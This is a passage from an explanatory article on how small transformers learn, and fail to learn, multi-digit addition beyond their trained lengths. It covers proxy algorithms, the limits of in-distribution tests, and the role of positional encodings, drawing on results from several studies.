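# Length generalisation in transformer arithmetic: when tests detect that a model has learned the wrong algorithm

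## How a transformer is trained and tested on addition

Length generalisation is the ability of a trained model to give correct answers on inputs longer than any it was trained on. Researchers study it mostly in transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, and often test it with the addition of two whole numbers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a small transformer on sums of up to seven digits and found that it could not add eight-digit numbers. A child who can do column addition with seven digits can also do it with eight, apart from careless mistakes, so the network had not learned column addition as a child does.

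### From digits to tokens

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are pieces cut from the text by a program. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, each character is a token, and the vocabulary has thirteen tokens: the ten digits, a plus sign, an equals sign and a line break. The solved problem 128+367=495 becomes eleven tokens, followed by a line break.

Large language models usually use tokenizers that group common strings of characters, which can split similar numbers in different ways. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) point out that such a tokenizer might split 132 into "1" and "32" but 232 into "23" and "2". After training on only 1,000 examples in this form, their model scored zero on numbers of five digits or more. With ten million examples, it got 30-digit addition right about 98%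 of the time, so more training data largely overcomes the problem. Most experiments on length generalisation avoid it by giving each digit its own token.

The networks here are mostly decoder-only transformers. At each position in the sequence, such a network uses only the tokens up to that position to assign every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model of Lee and colleagues has six layers and about 10.6 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training runs the network on solved problems and changes the weights to raise the probability of the correct next token. Some experimenters count errors only on the answer digits, as in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026). Others count them on the whole sequence, as Zhou, Bradley and colleagues at Apple did in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), even though randomly drawn operands (the numbers to be added)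 can't be predicted. A network trained from scratch on bare sums has to learn both carrying and place value from the examples.

To test the network, the experimenter gives it "128+367=" and takes the most probable next token as the first digit of the answer. The experimenter adds that digit to the end of the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence, repeating this until the end marker appears. The network therefore has one pass to produce each digit of the answer, including the first.

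### Attention and the order of tokens

Information moves between tokens by attention. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and every 7 starts as the same one. An attention layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the layer compares the query at i with the key at every position j up to i, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

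weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / (the sum of the same expression over all positions up to i)

output(i) = the sum over j of weight(i, j) × vⱼ

Here d is the length of the query vector. A layer runs several of these "heads" in parallel, then applies a small network to each position separately. For addition, when the model predicts the tens digit of the answer, the weight should fall on the tens digits of the two operands.

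The attention formula does not use the positions of tokens. In 47+15= and 74+15=, the query at the equals sign is compared with the same six keys in a different order, and a weighted average does not depend on order. A single attention layer therefore gives the same result at the equals sign for both problems, even though their answers are 62 and 89.

A transformer in which every position attends to every other is insensitive to token order unless something is added, but a decoder-only model picks up some position information unaided, as Zhou, Alon and colleagues at Google DeepMind review in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024). The information comes from the rule that no token can attend to later ones. In 47 the 4 can attend only to itself, while in 74 it can also attend to the 7, so its vector differs after the first layer and the second layer can use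 the difference. This signal is indirect, and addition requires finding exactly the right column. Most designs add one of many kinds of positional encoding, which gives explicit information about where each token stands.

### Column addition as two subtasks

Zhou and colleagues at DeepMind split addition into two parts. The first is operand alignment, which means finding the digits with the same place value in the two operands. The second is adding those two digits and the carry from the previous column.

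Adding one column of digits involves only 200 possible cases (ten digits in each number and a carry of 0 or 1), and a modest training set contains them all. Aligning digits of the same place value has no such limit, because the gap between them is one place more than the length of the second number. In 478+356, for example, the gap is four places. A network trained on operands of up to ten digits has been trained on gaps of up to eleven places, but an eleven-digit problem needs a gap of twelve. Place value is also hard to determine, since it depends on how many digits follow. Nogueira and colleagues suspect that their models had to count those digits and that the counting got harder as the numbers grew. Zhou and colleagues regard alignment as the main obstacle to length generalisation.

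Once the digits are lined up, units-first addition of 478 and 356 goes like this:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 and 6 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 7 and 5 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 and 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The answer is 834. Repeating the same three-number step works for operands of any length. This is the intended algorithm, the procedure that experimenters hope the network will learn. Lee and colleagues state as a lemma that when the sum is written in this order, each digit requires only the two digits in its column and the carry.

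The network can work out the carry from the digits already written, so it does not have to store it. Suppose it is about to write the hundreds digit, and in the tens column it has added 7 and 5 and written a 3. Seven and five make 12, which would have left a 2, so a carry must have come in from the units. The total was therefore 13, and a 1 carries into the hundreds. Zhou and colleagues at Apple compare the most recent output digit to a built-in scratchpad.

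In the usual order, the first token after the equals sign in 478 + 356 has to be 8. The hundreds digits, 4 and 3, make only 7, but the tens column carries 1. Here the tens digits alone determine that carry, since 7 and 5 make 12 whatever happens in the units. If 326 replaces 356, the tens digits sum to 9 and the column carries only if it receives a carry from the units. It receives one because 8 and 6 make 14, so the answer is 804. If 321 replaces 326, the units no longer carry and the answer is 799. Changing the last digit of the input has changed the first digit of the output from 8 to 7.

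A column that sums to nine passes an incoming carry along, and a carry chain is a run of columns through which one carry travels. Zhou and colleagues give the example 381 + 619 = 1000, where the carry starts in the units and runs through all three columns. Lee and colleagues state in a second lemma that, in general, a procedure that writes the leading digit first needs access to every digit of both operands before it writes anything. In a single problem, however, the leading digit may not depend on every digit. Two random digits sum to nine one time in ten, so in most random problems the first few columns determine the leading digit.

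At the equals sign, a transformer can attend to all the operand digits. But to write the leading digit of the answer first, it must resolve all the carries more or less in parallel in a single pass, because it has a fixed number of layers and cannot loop through the columns one after another. Zhou and colleagues wrote a program that does this in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, but it was much longer than their program for units-first addition. Many experimenters therefore have their models write the units digit first.

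### Exact match, and the problems it is measured on

The usual score is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every digit is right. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) also requires the end marker to be in the right place. Some work, such as *Procedural Pretraining*, scores each token separately, and these scores are not comparable with exact match. Exact match falls with length even if the model's procedure doesn't change. For example, a model that gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently of the others, will get about 90% of ten-digit answers entirely right and about 37% of hundred-digit answers.

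Interpreting a score also requires knowing which population of problems the test draws from. The training distribution is the rule the experimenter uses to draw training problems, including how long the operands are and how their digits are chosen. An in-distribution test draws new problems by the same rule.

A high score on such a test is some evidence that a model has not just memorised answers. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) notes that five-digit addition alone has 10 billion distinct questions, so a model cannot have stored the answers to more than a small fraction of them. Lee and colleagues tested this directly by withholding 500 numbers, half of all those with up to three digits, from training entirely. A model that wrote its answers units-first still scored 100% on the withheld numbers, so it had learned a rule of some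 kind.

The range of lengths over which the learned rule works depends heavily on the mix of lengths in the training data. Nogueira and colleagues drew numbers of up to 60 digits in two ways. In "balanced" sampling, they picked the number of digits first and then the operands, which makes short and long numbers about equally common. In "random" sampling, they picked uniformly from the whole range, so about 90% of the numbers have the full 60 digits. A model trained on balanced problems scored 1.000 on both kinds of test, while one trained on random problems scored 1.000 on random problems but 0.014 on balanced ones.

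So the second model scored perfectly on the in-distribution test but did very badly on numbers shorter than the ones it mostly saw in training. Similarly, after training on one-digit and three-digit operands, Lee and colleagues' model could not add two-digit ones.

Tests of length generalisation include numbers longer than any in the training data. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* trained on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested at every fifth length from 20 to 60 digits. Zhou and colleagues at DeepMind trained on 30 million decimal problems with operands of 1 to 40 digits and tested on operands of up to 100 digits, with 1,000 problems per length.

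Arithmetic suits this kind of work because a few lines of code can compute the right answer for every possible input. An experimenter can generate as many addition problems as the test needs, at any length, and check every digit of every output. In many other domains, long examples are rare. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this problem with collections of formal proofs and solutions to mathematics problems.

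Tests can also vary properties other than length. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) keeps the numbers at three digits or fewer and builds test sets from problems that uniform sampling under-represents: those with the largest possible carry in every column, those with highly correlated operands, and those with sums close to the point where the answer gains a digit. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) separates problems with no carry, one isolated carry, and a carry through every digit, and adds a fourth set whose digits suggest a long carry chain but do not form one. Researchers can use these sets to look for a proxy algorithm, which gives the same answers as column addition on nearly all problems resembling the training data but systematically different answers elsewhere.

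### Early results, 2019 to 2022

Later work has overtaken parts of the early research described here. In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer on generated school mathematics and tested it on two sets of problems, one similar to the training problems and one with larger or longer problems. Average accuracy was 0.76 on the first set and 0.50 on the second, though the two sets cover different selections of question types. On addition, the model coped well with larger numbers than it had trained on but failed completely when it had to add more numbers together than in training.

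In 2021, Nogueira and colleagues tested transformers on addition with long operands. Three models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 digits, all scored zero at 20 digits. When training extended to 50 digits, the largest model scored 0.988 at 60 digits. They still concluded that their models had not learned a rule independent of length. Larger models also did not always score higher. With the same 50-digit training, the 220-million-parameter model scored 0.862 and the 770-million-parameter model scored 0.442.

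A year later Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters and found that scores were near-perfect at the trained lengths but fell rapidly beyond them. Increasing model size helped little. They tested parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of ones) and tracing the values of variables through a short program, rather than addition. On parity they also found that models with the same architecture and data, and roughly the same in-distribution loss, could behave very differently on longer inputs.

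Transformers can learn to add numbers longer than those they were trained on, despite the general pessimism of earlier years. By 2024, the best of ten training runs by Zhou and colleagues at DeepMind went from 40 digits in training to 100 in testing, with more than 98% exact match. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) summarises work on number formats and positional encodings as extending length two- to threefold, with high but imperfect exact match. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) still describes ordinary transformers as struggling to extend even binary addition to longer inputs unless the input includes index hints, which are markers that label digits of equal place value.

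## Proxy algorithms and why an in-distribution test can miss them

A network that adds unseen three-digit numbers perfectly has learned some rule, but that rule may be a proxy algorithm and not column addition.

### What counts as a proxy

Let f be the function the experimenter wants the network to learn, here addition, and let D be the training distribution. A procedure g is a proxy algorithm for f if two conditions hold:

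1. g and f agree on a set of inputs that carries nearly all the probability of D.
2. There is some other class of inputs, such as all problems above a certain length, on which g gives wrong answers even when the network carries it out without error.

Suppose a network is trained to add numbers of up to five digits and learns a separate table for each place (units, tens and so on). For every pair of digits and incoming carry, each table lists the digit to write and the carry to pass on. The five tables give the right answer to every sum in this range, including sums that were not in the training data. A person who noticed that the tables were identical would reuse one for the sixth column, but the network has no table for that column. Sharing one table across all five places would not have reduced its errors on the training problems.

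The rule is undefined at the sixth digit, but a network always outputs something. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, work out what that would be for an idealised transformer that identifies each digit by its absolute position. The transformer trains without limit on sums whose longer operand has n digits. Column n + 1 of the training answers never holds anything but a carry, so the network can write only 0 or 1 there, and further left it writes zeros. They conclude that it approximates

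g(a, b) = (a mod 10ⁿ) + (b mod 10ⁿ)

where a mod 10ⁿ is the number formed by the last n digits of a. With n = 4, this rule gives 6912 for 1234 + 5678, which is right. It also gives 6912 for 91234 + 15678, where the right answer is 106912. Whenever an operand has more than n digits, the answer is too small by at least 10ⁿ. The derivation treats the digits as already sorted by place value. Real networks have to do that sorting themselves, so their errors may be messier.

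A proxy algorithm passes an in-distribution test because it generalises to new problems like those in training, though not as far as the experimenter hoped. The same test would expose a model that had only memorised answers.

A network that follows column addition but occasionally misreads a digit makes another kind of error, a slip, which no formula like the one above predicts. Large language models make errors that could be of either kind, and counting wrong answers is not enough to tell them apart.

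### Shortcuts that are valid at the trained lengths

Researchers also use "shortcut" to describe what networks learn. The word often means a misleading regularity in the data, but *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a solution that can be entirely correct.

Their subject is the finite-state automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and keeps a state with a limited number of values. After each symbol it updates the state by a fixed rule:

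new state = δ(old state, symbol)

Units-first addition fits this description, with a pair of digits as the symbol and the carry as the state. Processing one column at a time, the automaton takes T steps for T columns, while a transformer usually has far fewer than T layers. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a family of networks, one for each length T, in which the number of layers grows more slowly than T. Each network must give exactly the automaton's states on every input of length T.

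Carries can be computed without working through the columns one at a time. Each column always sends out a carry, never sends one out or, if its digits total 9, passes on any carry it receives. Two neighbouring columns form a block that also behaves in one of these three ways, because the higher column determines the result unless its digits total 9, in which case the lower column does. Blocks can be merged in the same way, so merging them in pairs handles 8 columns in three rounds and 1,024 in ten. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can use this kind of merging to simulate any finite-state automaton, with depth that grows as the logarithm of the input length T.

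A network that did this for ten-digit numbers would get every ten-digit problem right, however long the carry chain, so it would not be a proxy at that length. The definition does not cover what the same network does with eleven digits.

Trained networks may learn a shortcut only partially. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs scored above 99% on unseen sequences. Exact solutions exist in theory, but Liu and colleagues point out that testing cannot establish whether a network is 100% accurate. Even with two symbols, there are about 10³⁰ sequences of length 100, too many to test.

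A network that errs on only a fraction of a percent of an in-distribution test can still be less accurate on other sequences of the same length. This happened with networks trained to simulate the parity automaton, which tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In training, each symbol was a one with probability 0.5. Liu and colleagues kept the test sequences at length 100 but changed that probability, and accuracy fell further the more they changed it. They suspect that the networks count the ones and then look up whether the count is odd or even, which works only for counts that are common in training. Fewer than one random sequence in 50,000 has more than 70 ones. A network with no lookup entries for counts above 70 would therefore lose almost nothing on an in-distribution test, but it would have to guess on sequences made up mostly of ones.

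Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Recurrent networks, which apply the same update rule to each symbol in turn, kept perfect accuracy on both tests. Liu and colleagues conclude that a partly learned shortcut in their sense can become a shortcut in the other, misleading sense.

### Why equal scores leave the rule open

The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

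1. A score on problems drawn from D limits the error rate on D and on no other distribution.
2. Several different rules have the same score on D.
3. Therefore the score alone cannot show which of those rules the network follows.

If a model correctly answers all N problems drawn at random from a distribution D, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate on D is below about 3/N, or 0.3% for a test of 1,000 problems. The model could still fail on every problem in a rare class. For example, when two random ten-digit numbers are added, the probability that a carry starts in the units column and passes through the other nine because the digits in each sum to nine is about 4.5 in 10 billion. A test of 1,000 problems has roughly one chance in two million of containing such a problem. A large enough test would probably contain one, but if training stopped at five digits, no in-distribution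 test of any size would contain a six-digit operand.

The five-digit case illustrates the second premise. Column addition, five separate tables and the rule that adds only the last five digits all score 100% on operands of up to five digits. So does a rule that adds correctly up to five digits and outputs 7 for anything longer.

A perfect score is equally probable whether the model uses column addition or five tables, so it does not change the odds between them. Someone who thought column addition twice as likely before the test should still think it twice as likely afterwards.

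How likely a particular network is to learn column addition, before any test results, depends on how easily gradient training reaches that rule compared with the others. Column addition may be the simplest of these rules for a person to write down, but experiments are needed to find out which rule is easiest for the network to learn.

A high score still rules out every hypothesis that predicted a low one, so a test is more informative when it uses problems on which rival rules give different answers. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) does this with logical and shift operations on six-bit integers. Each problem chains two of seven operations, giving 49 ordered pairs. A network with about 180,000 weights has to identify the pair from a worked example and apply it to a new number. Training leaves out one pair completely, and the test uses only that pair.

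On the withheld pairs reported in detail, a simple feed-forward network and a nearest-neighbour method, which copies from the most similar training examples, both score 0%. Kernel regression, a standard method of smooth interpolation, reaches at most 18.2%. The transformer beats these baselines on every withheld pair, which is evidence that it does not merely interpolate between similar examples. The same success on a random hold-out, where all 49 pairs appear in training, would have been much weaker evidence.

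### Networks that add only at the trained lengths

To train the network that could not add two-digit numbers, Lee and colleagues removed the problems with two-digit operands from a set of 10,000 addition problems, which left 7,655 with operands of one or three digits. The network wrote its answers starting with the units digit. On a test of 100 random problems at each length from one to four digits, it failed at both two and four digits.

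Lee and colleagues trained one network, which wrote its answers in the usual order, on problems of up to seven digits, and it failed at eight. Its training set held 16,650 problems for each length except one digit, which had 100. Another network trained on ten-digit binary numbers and failed at eleven. They saw no network succeed beyond its trained lengths.

The failure at two digits is the most informative of these, since the network could handle many larger numbers. A network with separate tables for the units, tens and hundreds would have succeeded if it could find the right column. Xu and colleagues' idealised transformer does succeed on sums shorter than those in training. The failure therefore suggests a rule tied to positions in the written sequence. In the one-digit and three-digit training problems, the second character of the first operand was either missing or a tens digit. In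 47 + 15 it is a units digit, which never appeared in that position during training.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues gives a view of how far a network shares what it learns between columns. They removed the digit 5 from a single place in the training data, for instance the units, and left it in the others. Completely separate tables would then have no entries for a 5 in that place, while a fully shared rule could take them from the other columns. The results for units-first answers fall in between:

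| Place from which 5 was missing | Accuracy on problems with a 5 there | Same problems, nothing removed |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 66% | 99.90% |
| Tens | 94.20% | 99.95% |
| Hundreds | 85.45% | 100% |

This makes both extremes unlikely, but it does not prove that the columns share a rule, because a network might instead interpolate the entry for 5 from those for 4 and 6.

Lee and colleagues trained a network to write out its working when adding numbers of up to three digits, which made its errors on longer numbers visible. Given 8465 + 3541, it dropped a random digit from each number, copying them as 846 and 351. It then described each as having three digits and added them correctly to get 1197, but the answer to the original problem is 12006.

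Lee and colleagues describe what their networks learned as "a mapping function constrained to trained digit lengths", and say on their conference poster that it is clearly not the actual algorithm of addition. A network that could add columns but not locate them in a longer number would fail in the same way, so the scores support the second claim only if "algorithm" includes locating the columns. Later work suggests that locating them is a large part of the problem. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* reports up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums after training on 20-digit numbers, when each digit is labelled with its position in its number.

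### Taking one failure apart

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, tries to separate the difficulties that a single failing score combines. This single-author preprint uses tiny networks, with either one layer of width 16 or two layers of width 32. The networks train on all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. These problems include all 200 column cases, so a failure on three-digit numbers cannot come from a column case missing from training.

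Before testing any network, Shintani examines what it takes to pass a random hold-out test, using a lookup table in place of a network. The lookup table records the column facts found in the training problems and combines them to produce answers. Each row below withholds a different part of the two-digit problems. The last column gives the score if the lookup table can also use the fact that a + b = b + a.

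| Problems withheld for testing | Share for which the table has every fact | Accuracy | Accuracy with swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Certain pairs of units digits | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.850 |
| Certain tens digits with a carry | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.701 |
| Carry chains | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unfamiliar order of operands | 0.091 | 0.091 | 1.000 |

The table's perfect score on the random split is almost certain. Even the rarer column facts, those for tens digits that receive a carry, each occur in 45 of the 10,000 problems. The chance that a random 20% sample holds out all 45 problems for a given fact is less than one in 10³¹. Passing the random split therefore doesn't show that a network can do more than this table.

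The table scores zero on carry chains because every problem in that test requires at least one fact it lacks, not because it applies a wrong rule. The zero for units digits suggests that it also stores separate facts for each place, since otherwise it could have used the tens column's facts to fill the gaps. The comparison shows that the random split never requires the missing facts, but it does not by itself show a network following a proxy algorithm.

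#### A leading zero

The networks give more direct evidence. A one-layer network with learned absolute positions got 92.0% of the two-digit sums exactly right. When Shintani added a leading zero to every number, so that 49+07=056 became 049+007=0056, that share fell to 0.08%. Both figures are averages over five random seeds.

Neither the numbers nor the sums had changed, so this clearly shows that the network's rule depended on layout. The 0.920 accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because training covered every two-digit problem and the network still failed on 8% of problems it had already seen.

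Four alternative ways of handling position, including three meant to reflect the structure of addition, also left exact match on the longer layout at 0.0006 or lower. Two of them raised the share of characters predicted correctly from 0.201 to 0.332 and 0.357. Only training on both layouts helped much, raising exact match on the longer layout to 0.443. However, it also lowered the two-digit score to 0.589, and exact match stayed at zero on genuine three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds.

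#### The hundreds digit as a carry flag

In all of these training problems, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 if it does not. Two rules fit this equally well. One adds the hundreds digits and the carry, and the other outputs only the carry. For 241 + 320 = 561, the first rule gives a hundreds digit of 5 and the second gives 0.

Shintani's networks behaved as though they followed the second. After training on both layouts, a network with a position scheme based on place value got at most 0.7% of answers right on any of three sets of three-digit sums. When it reached the hundreds digit, its raw score for the carry digit was far above its score for the true digit, by 99 to 288 points on average.

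More training on duplicates of familiar problems did not change this preference, but the same amount of data aimed at the hundreds digit reversed it. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the network then got the top two digits right 69% of the time, compared with almost never before. Since both runs added the same amount of data, the content of that data made the difference. The carry flag closely fits the definition of a proxy, and Xu and colleagues' derivation also predicts it for the first column beyond the trained range.

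#### Joining the digits, and the tens

In that same set, even when the top two digits were right, the two lower digits were both right only 5% of the time, so exact match was only 3.3%. Shintani then trained the same repaired network further on four datasets of equal size and compared the results. In sums with a carry into the hundreds, data on the upper digits alone gave an exact match of 41.4%, no better than the control at 41.6%. Data on the lower digits alone gave 51.2%, and data that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones gave 70.0%. This combined data also gave the best results in the two-layer network, on all three sets of sums and in all five paired seeds.

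When the two-layer network got the top two digits right but the answer wrong, the tens digit was the only error in 95 to 97% of cases. On average, that digit was too small when the tens column did not carry into the hundreds and too large when it did. Training that targeted this error raised exact-match accuracy on sums that reach four digits from 0.664 to 0.822, with an improvement in nine of ten seeds.

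Shintani lists several limits. The networks and data are deliberately small, the alternative position schemes are simplified versions of published ones, and the experiments do not systematically vary model size, training method or number format. The evidence for the carry flag comes from outputs, raw scores and attention patterns, without a full account of the circuit in the weights.

The later stages also don't seem to measure length generalisation. The control packs repeat familiar problems, so the successful packs appear to work by supplying examples from outside the original range. These packs help diagnose what a network has yet to learn about three-digit sums, but a score of 0.822 after training on them is not evidence that two-digit training can generalise to three digits. Since each stage can be observed only after the previous one is repaired, the order of the stages may partly reflect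 the order of the repairs.

### Unusual problems at the trained lengths

Some networks that score highly in-distribution also do well on unusual problems of the same length. The networks in *Shattered Compositionality* add two, three or four numbers below 1,000 and write the answer starting from the units digit. Those that scored above 97% on random problems stayed generally accurate on the paper's hard-carry test and other structured test sets. Accuracy fell as the number of operands rose, especially on hard carries and on sums near the point where the answer gains a digit.

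The frequency of hard-carry problems in training may explain part of this pattern. About 13% of uniformly drawn two-operand problems would qualify for the hard-carry test, so the networks had plenty of practice with them. The share falls to about 0.6% for three operands and about 0.01% for four. Adding four numbers is also harder, so rarity alone cannot explain the drop in accuracy. But with two operands, this hard-carry test mostly covers familiar problems, and passing it is little evidence of how a network handles carry chains that random sampling almost never produces.

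## Positional encodings: how the model finds the digits to add

A leading zero was enough to make Shintani's small networks add incorrectly, and the network that Lee and colleagues trained dropped digits when it copied numbers of an unfamiliar length. In both cases the network appears to have failed to identify which digits belong together. A transformer finds matching digits through its attention weights, and the positional encoding largely determines how those weights depend on position.

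### Absolute positions

The simplest positional encoding numbers the tokens from left to right and has one vector for each number. The network adds that vector to the token's own vector before the first layer:

hⱼ = eⱼ + pⱼ

Here eⱼ depends only on the token at position j (a 7, for example) and pⱼ only on the position. Training usually sets the position vectors along with the other weights. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, multiply out what this does when the first layer compares the query at position i with the key at position j. The score has four parts:

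score(i, j) = eᵢᵀM eⱼ + eᵢᵀM pⱼ + pᵢᵀM eⱼ + pᵢᵀM pⱼ

M combines the learned query and key matrices. The last part matters most for finding a column because it depends on the two positions, not on the digits in them.

Suppose the input is 42+39= and the network writes the units digit first. The equals sign is at position 6, and the digits to add, 2 and 9, are at positions 2 and 5. Training can match the equals sign to these digits by adjusting p₂, p₅ and p₆. In 142+39=, the equals sign is at position 7 and the units digits are at positions 3 and 6. This match involves a different set of vectors, so the network has to learn it separately.

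A model that learns a separate vector for each position can find the digits to add for every length in the training data. But if training stops at five digits, a solved problem has at most 18 tokens, while a six-digit problem can have 21, so the vectors for the last three positions are untrained. Some of the trained vectors don't help either, because positions change roles. In a sum of two six-digit numbers, position 14 holds the equals sign, but in training it held only digits of the answer. Some networks compute the position vectors from sines and cosines, which gives every position a vector, but the matrices that use those vectors are still trained only on the shorter range.

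Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, prove a version of this failure for a much simplified network with one linear attention layer. The task is also simpler than addition, since each output is a fixed mixture of the input at the same place and its two neighbours. Even with unlimited data, gradient descent with slight weight decay shrinks the position vectors to almost nothing for places that hold only zeros during training, and the network fails at those places.

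In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), Jelassi, Wu and colleagues compared absolute positions on real sums with relative positions, which encode the distance between two tokens. Their networks are encoder-only, which means that every position attends to every other and the network outputs all the digits of the answer at once. They trained on operands of up to five digits and filled the unused places to the right of each number with padding. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on longer sums, averaged over three random seeds. A universal transformer uses the same weights in every layer.

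| Network | Positions | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 6 layers | Absolute | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | Relative | 100 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 21.3 |
| Transformer, 10 layers | Relative | 98.9 | 74.6 | 47.3 | 0.4 |
| Universal, 6 layers | Relative | 92.1 | 70.6 | 31.2 | 0.1 |
| Universal, 10 layers | Absolute | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal, 10 layers | Relative | 100 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 18.2 |

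All these networks scored 100% on sums of the trained lengths, so the in-distribution test did not reveal the difference. Relative positions did not guarantee success either. The larger network did better among the universal transformers but worse among the ordinary ones, and every network did badly on 20-digit sums.

Jelassi and colleagues tested whether relative positions help because they make it easy to find the neighbouring column, where a carry comes from. They trained networks to add without carrying, so that 99 and 35 give 24. Networks with absolute positions still failed on longer numbers, so the carry can't have been the main obstacle. These networks almost always got the five leftmost digits right, which were the places they had trained on. With relative positions, all the middle digits of the answer improved together during training, while with absolute positions each improved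 at its own time. This is consistent with networks learning one rule for all columns with relative positions and a separate rule for each column with absolute positions, though learning curves alone do not prove it.

Untrained positions seem to explain only part of the failure. A network with absolute positions still scored 73.3% at ten digits and 21.3% at 20 when it had to give only the last two digits of the sum. Because the padding was on the right, those two digits stood in positions that had held only padding during training. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that absolute positions work better when the length of the answer is constant.

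### Relative positions and the gap between operands

Sabbaghi and colleagues use a relative encoding with one learned vector for each distance:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · (kⱼ + pᵢ₋ⱼ)

If the whole problem moves three places to the right, every distance stays the same and so does every score.

Without padding, the distance between matching digits still grows with the length of the second number, so longer numbers produce distances the model did not see in training. Padding prevents this. Jelassi and colleagues give each operand 20 places in their tests, so the matching digits of two equally long numbers are always 21 places apart, whether the numbers have five digits or 20. Sabbaghi and colleagues pad on the left instead, which keeps the distance constant even when the numbers differ in length. In both experiments, the padding partly aligns the digits before the network processes them.

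Sabbaghi and colleagues used this layout to train encoder-only networks on sums of up to five digits. Accuracy collapsed at six digits with absolute positions but stayed high far beyond that with relative positions. The accuracy with relative positions fluctuated from one stage of training to the next, and the researchers used a small set of longer problems to pick the best stage. It declined gradually as the numbers grew, then fell abruptly at 50 digits, where the numbers fill the layout and no padding separates them. Every training problem had padding after the plus sign, and Sabbaghi and colleagues think the network had come to depend on it.

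They also tried to teach absolute-position networks the same symmetry by adding equal numbers of zeros to the right of both operands in the training data, so that 42+39 might also appear as 4200+3900. The resulting network scored above 99.9% on unseen problems of this kind but failed on ordinary ten-digit sums. Most of its errors were in the units digit, even though it could add single-digit numbers. In the training data, a digit beyond the fifth place always came with a zero in the units place, and the network had apparently learned that connection. The added zeros were meant to prevent a proxy algorithm, as defined earlier, but they led the network to learn one.

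Relative positions did not remove all carry errors. Accuracy fell as carry chains got longer, but runs of columns that each produce their own carry had little effect. Including more long chains in the five-digit training data improved results on 40-digit problems with long chains.

### Encodings made for text, and no encoding at all

Most language models use encodings that their designers made for text, where the exact distance between two words matters less than it does between two digits. These encodings change the attention score in different ways:

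| Scheme | Score of key j for query i | What happens at longer distances |
|---|---|---|
| T5 relative bias | qᵢ·kⱼ + b(i − j) | Every distance from 128 up has the same learned bias |
| ALiBi | qᵢ·kⱼ − m(i − j) | The penalty keeps growing in a straight line |
| Rotary (RoPE) | qᵢᵀ R((j − i)θ) kⱼ | The rotation reaches angles absent from training |
| FIRE | qᵢ·kⱼ + f(log(c(i − j) + 1) / log(c·max(i, L) + 1)) | The input to f stays between 0 and 1 |
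| None (NoPE) | qᵢ·kⱼ | The formula contains no distance |

The first scheme, named after the language model T5, has 32 learned bias values. Each distance up to 15 has its own value, and longer distances share values in groups that widen with distance. Distances from 40 to 45 all share one value, for example, so in a long sum the bias alone cannot distinguish neighbouring columns.

ALiBi lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance, with a different slope m for each attention head. In a layer with eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 to 1/256. In the steepest head, the score of a token 20 places back falls by 10, which divides its weight by about 22,000 compared with an equally good match at distance zero. In the shallowest head, the score falls by only 0.08. As the operands grow, the digits to be added move further from the answer, and most heads lower their scores more.

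RoPE rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. The positions affect the query-key dot product only through their difference, so RoPE is a relative encoding in form. Many current language models use it.

FIRE divides the distance by the current position, with both on a logarithmic scale, and feeds the ratio to a small learned network f. The constants c and L are also learned. The input to f stays between 0 and 1 however long the sequence is. Zhou and colleagues at DeepMind used FIRE in their recipe for 100-digit sums, though their results varied widely between training runs.

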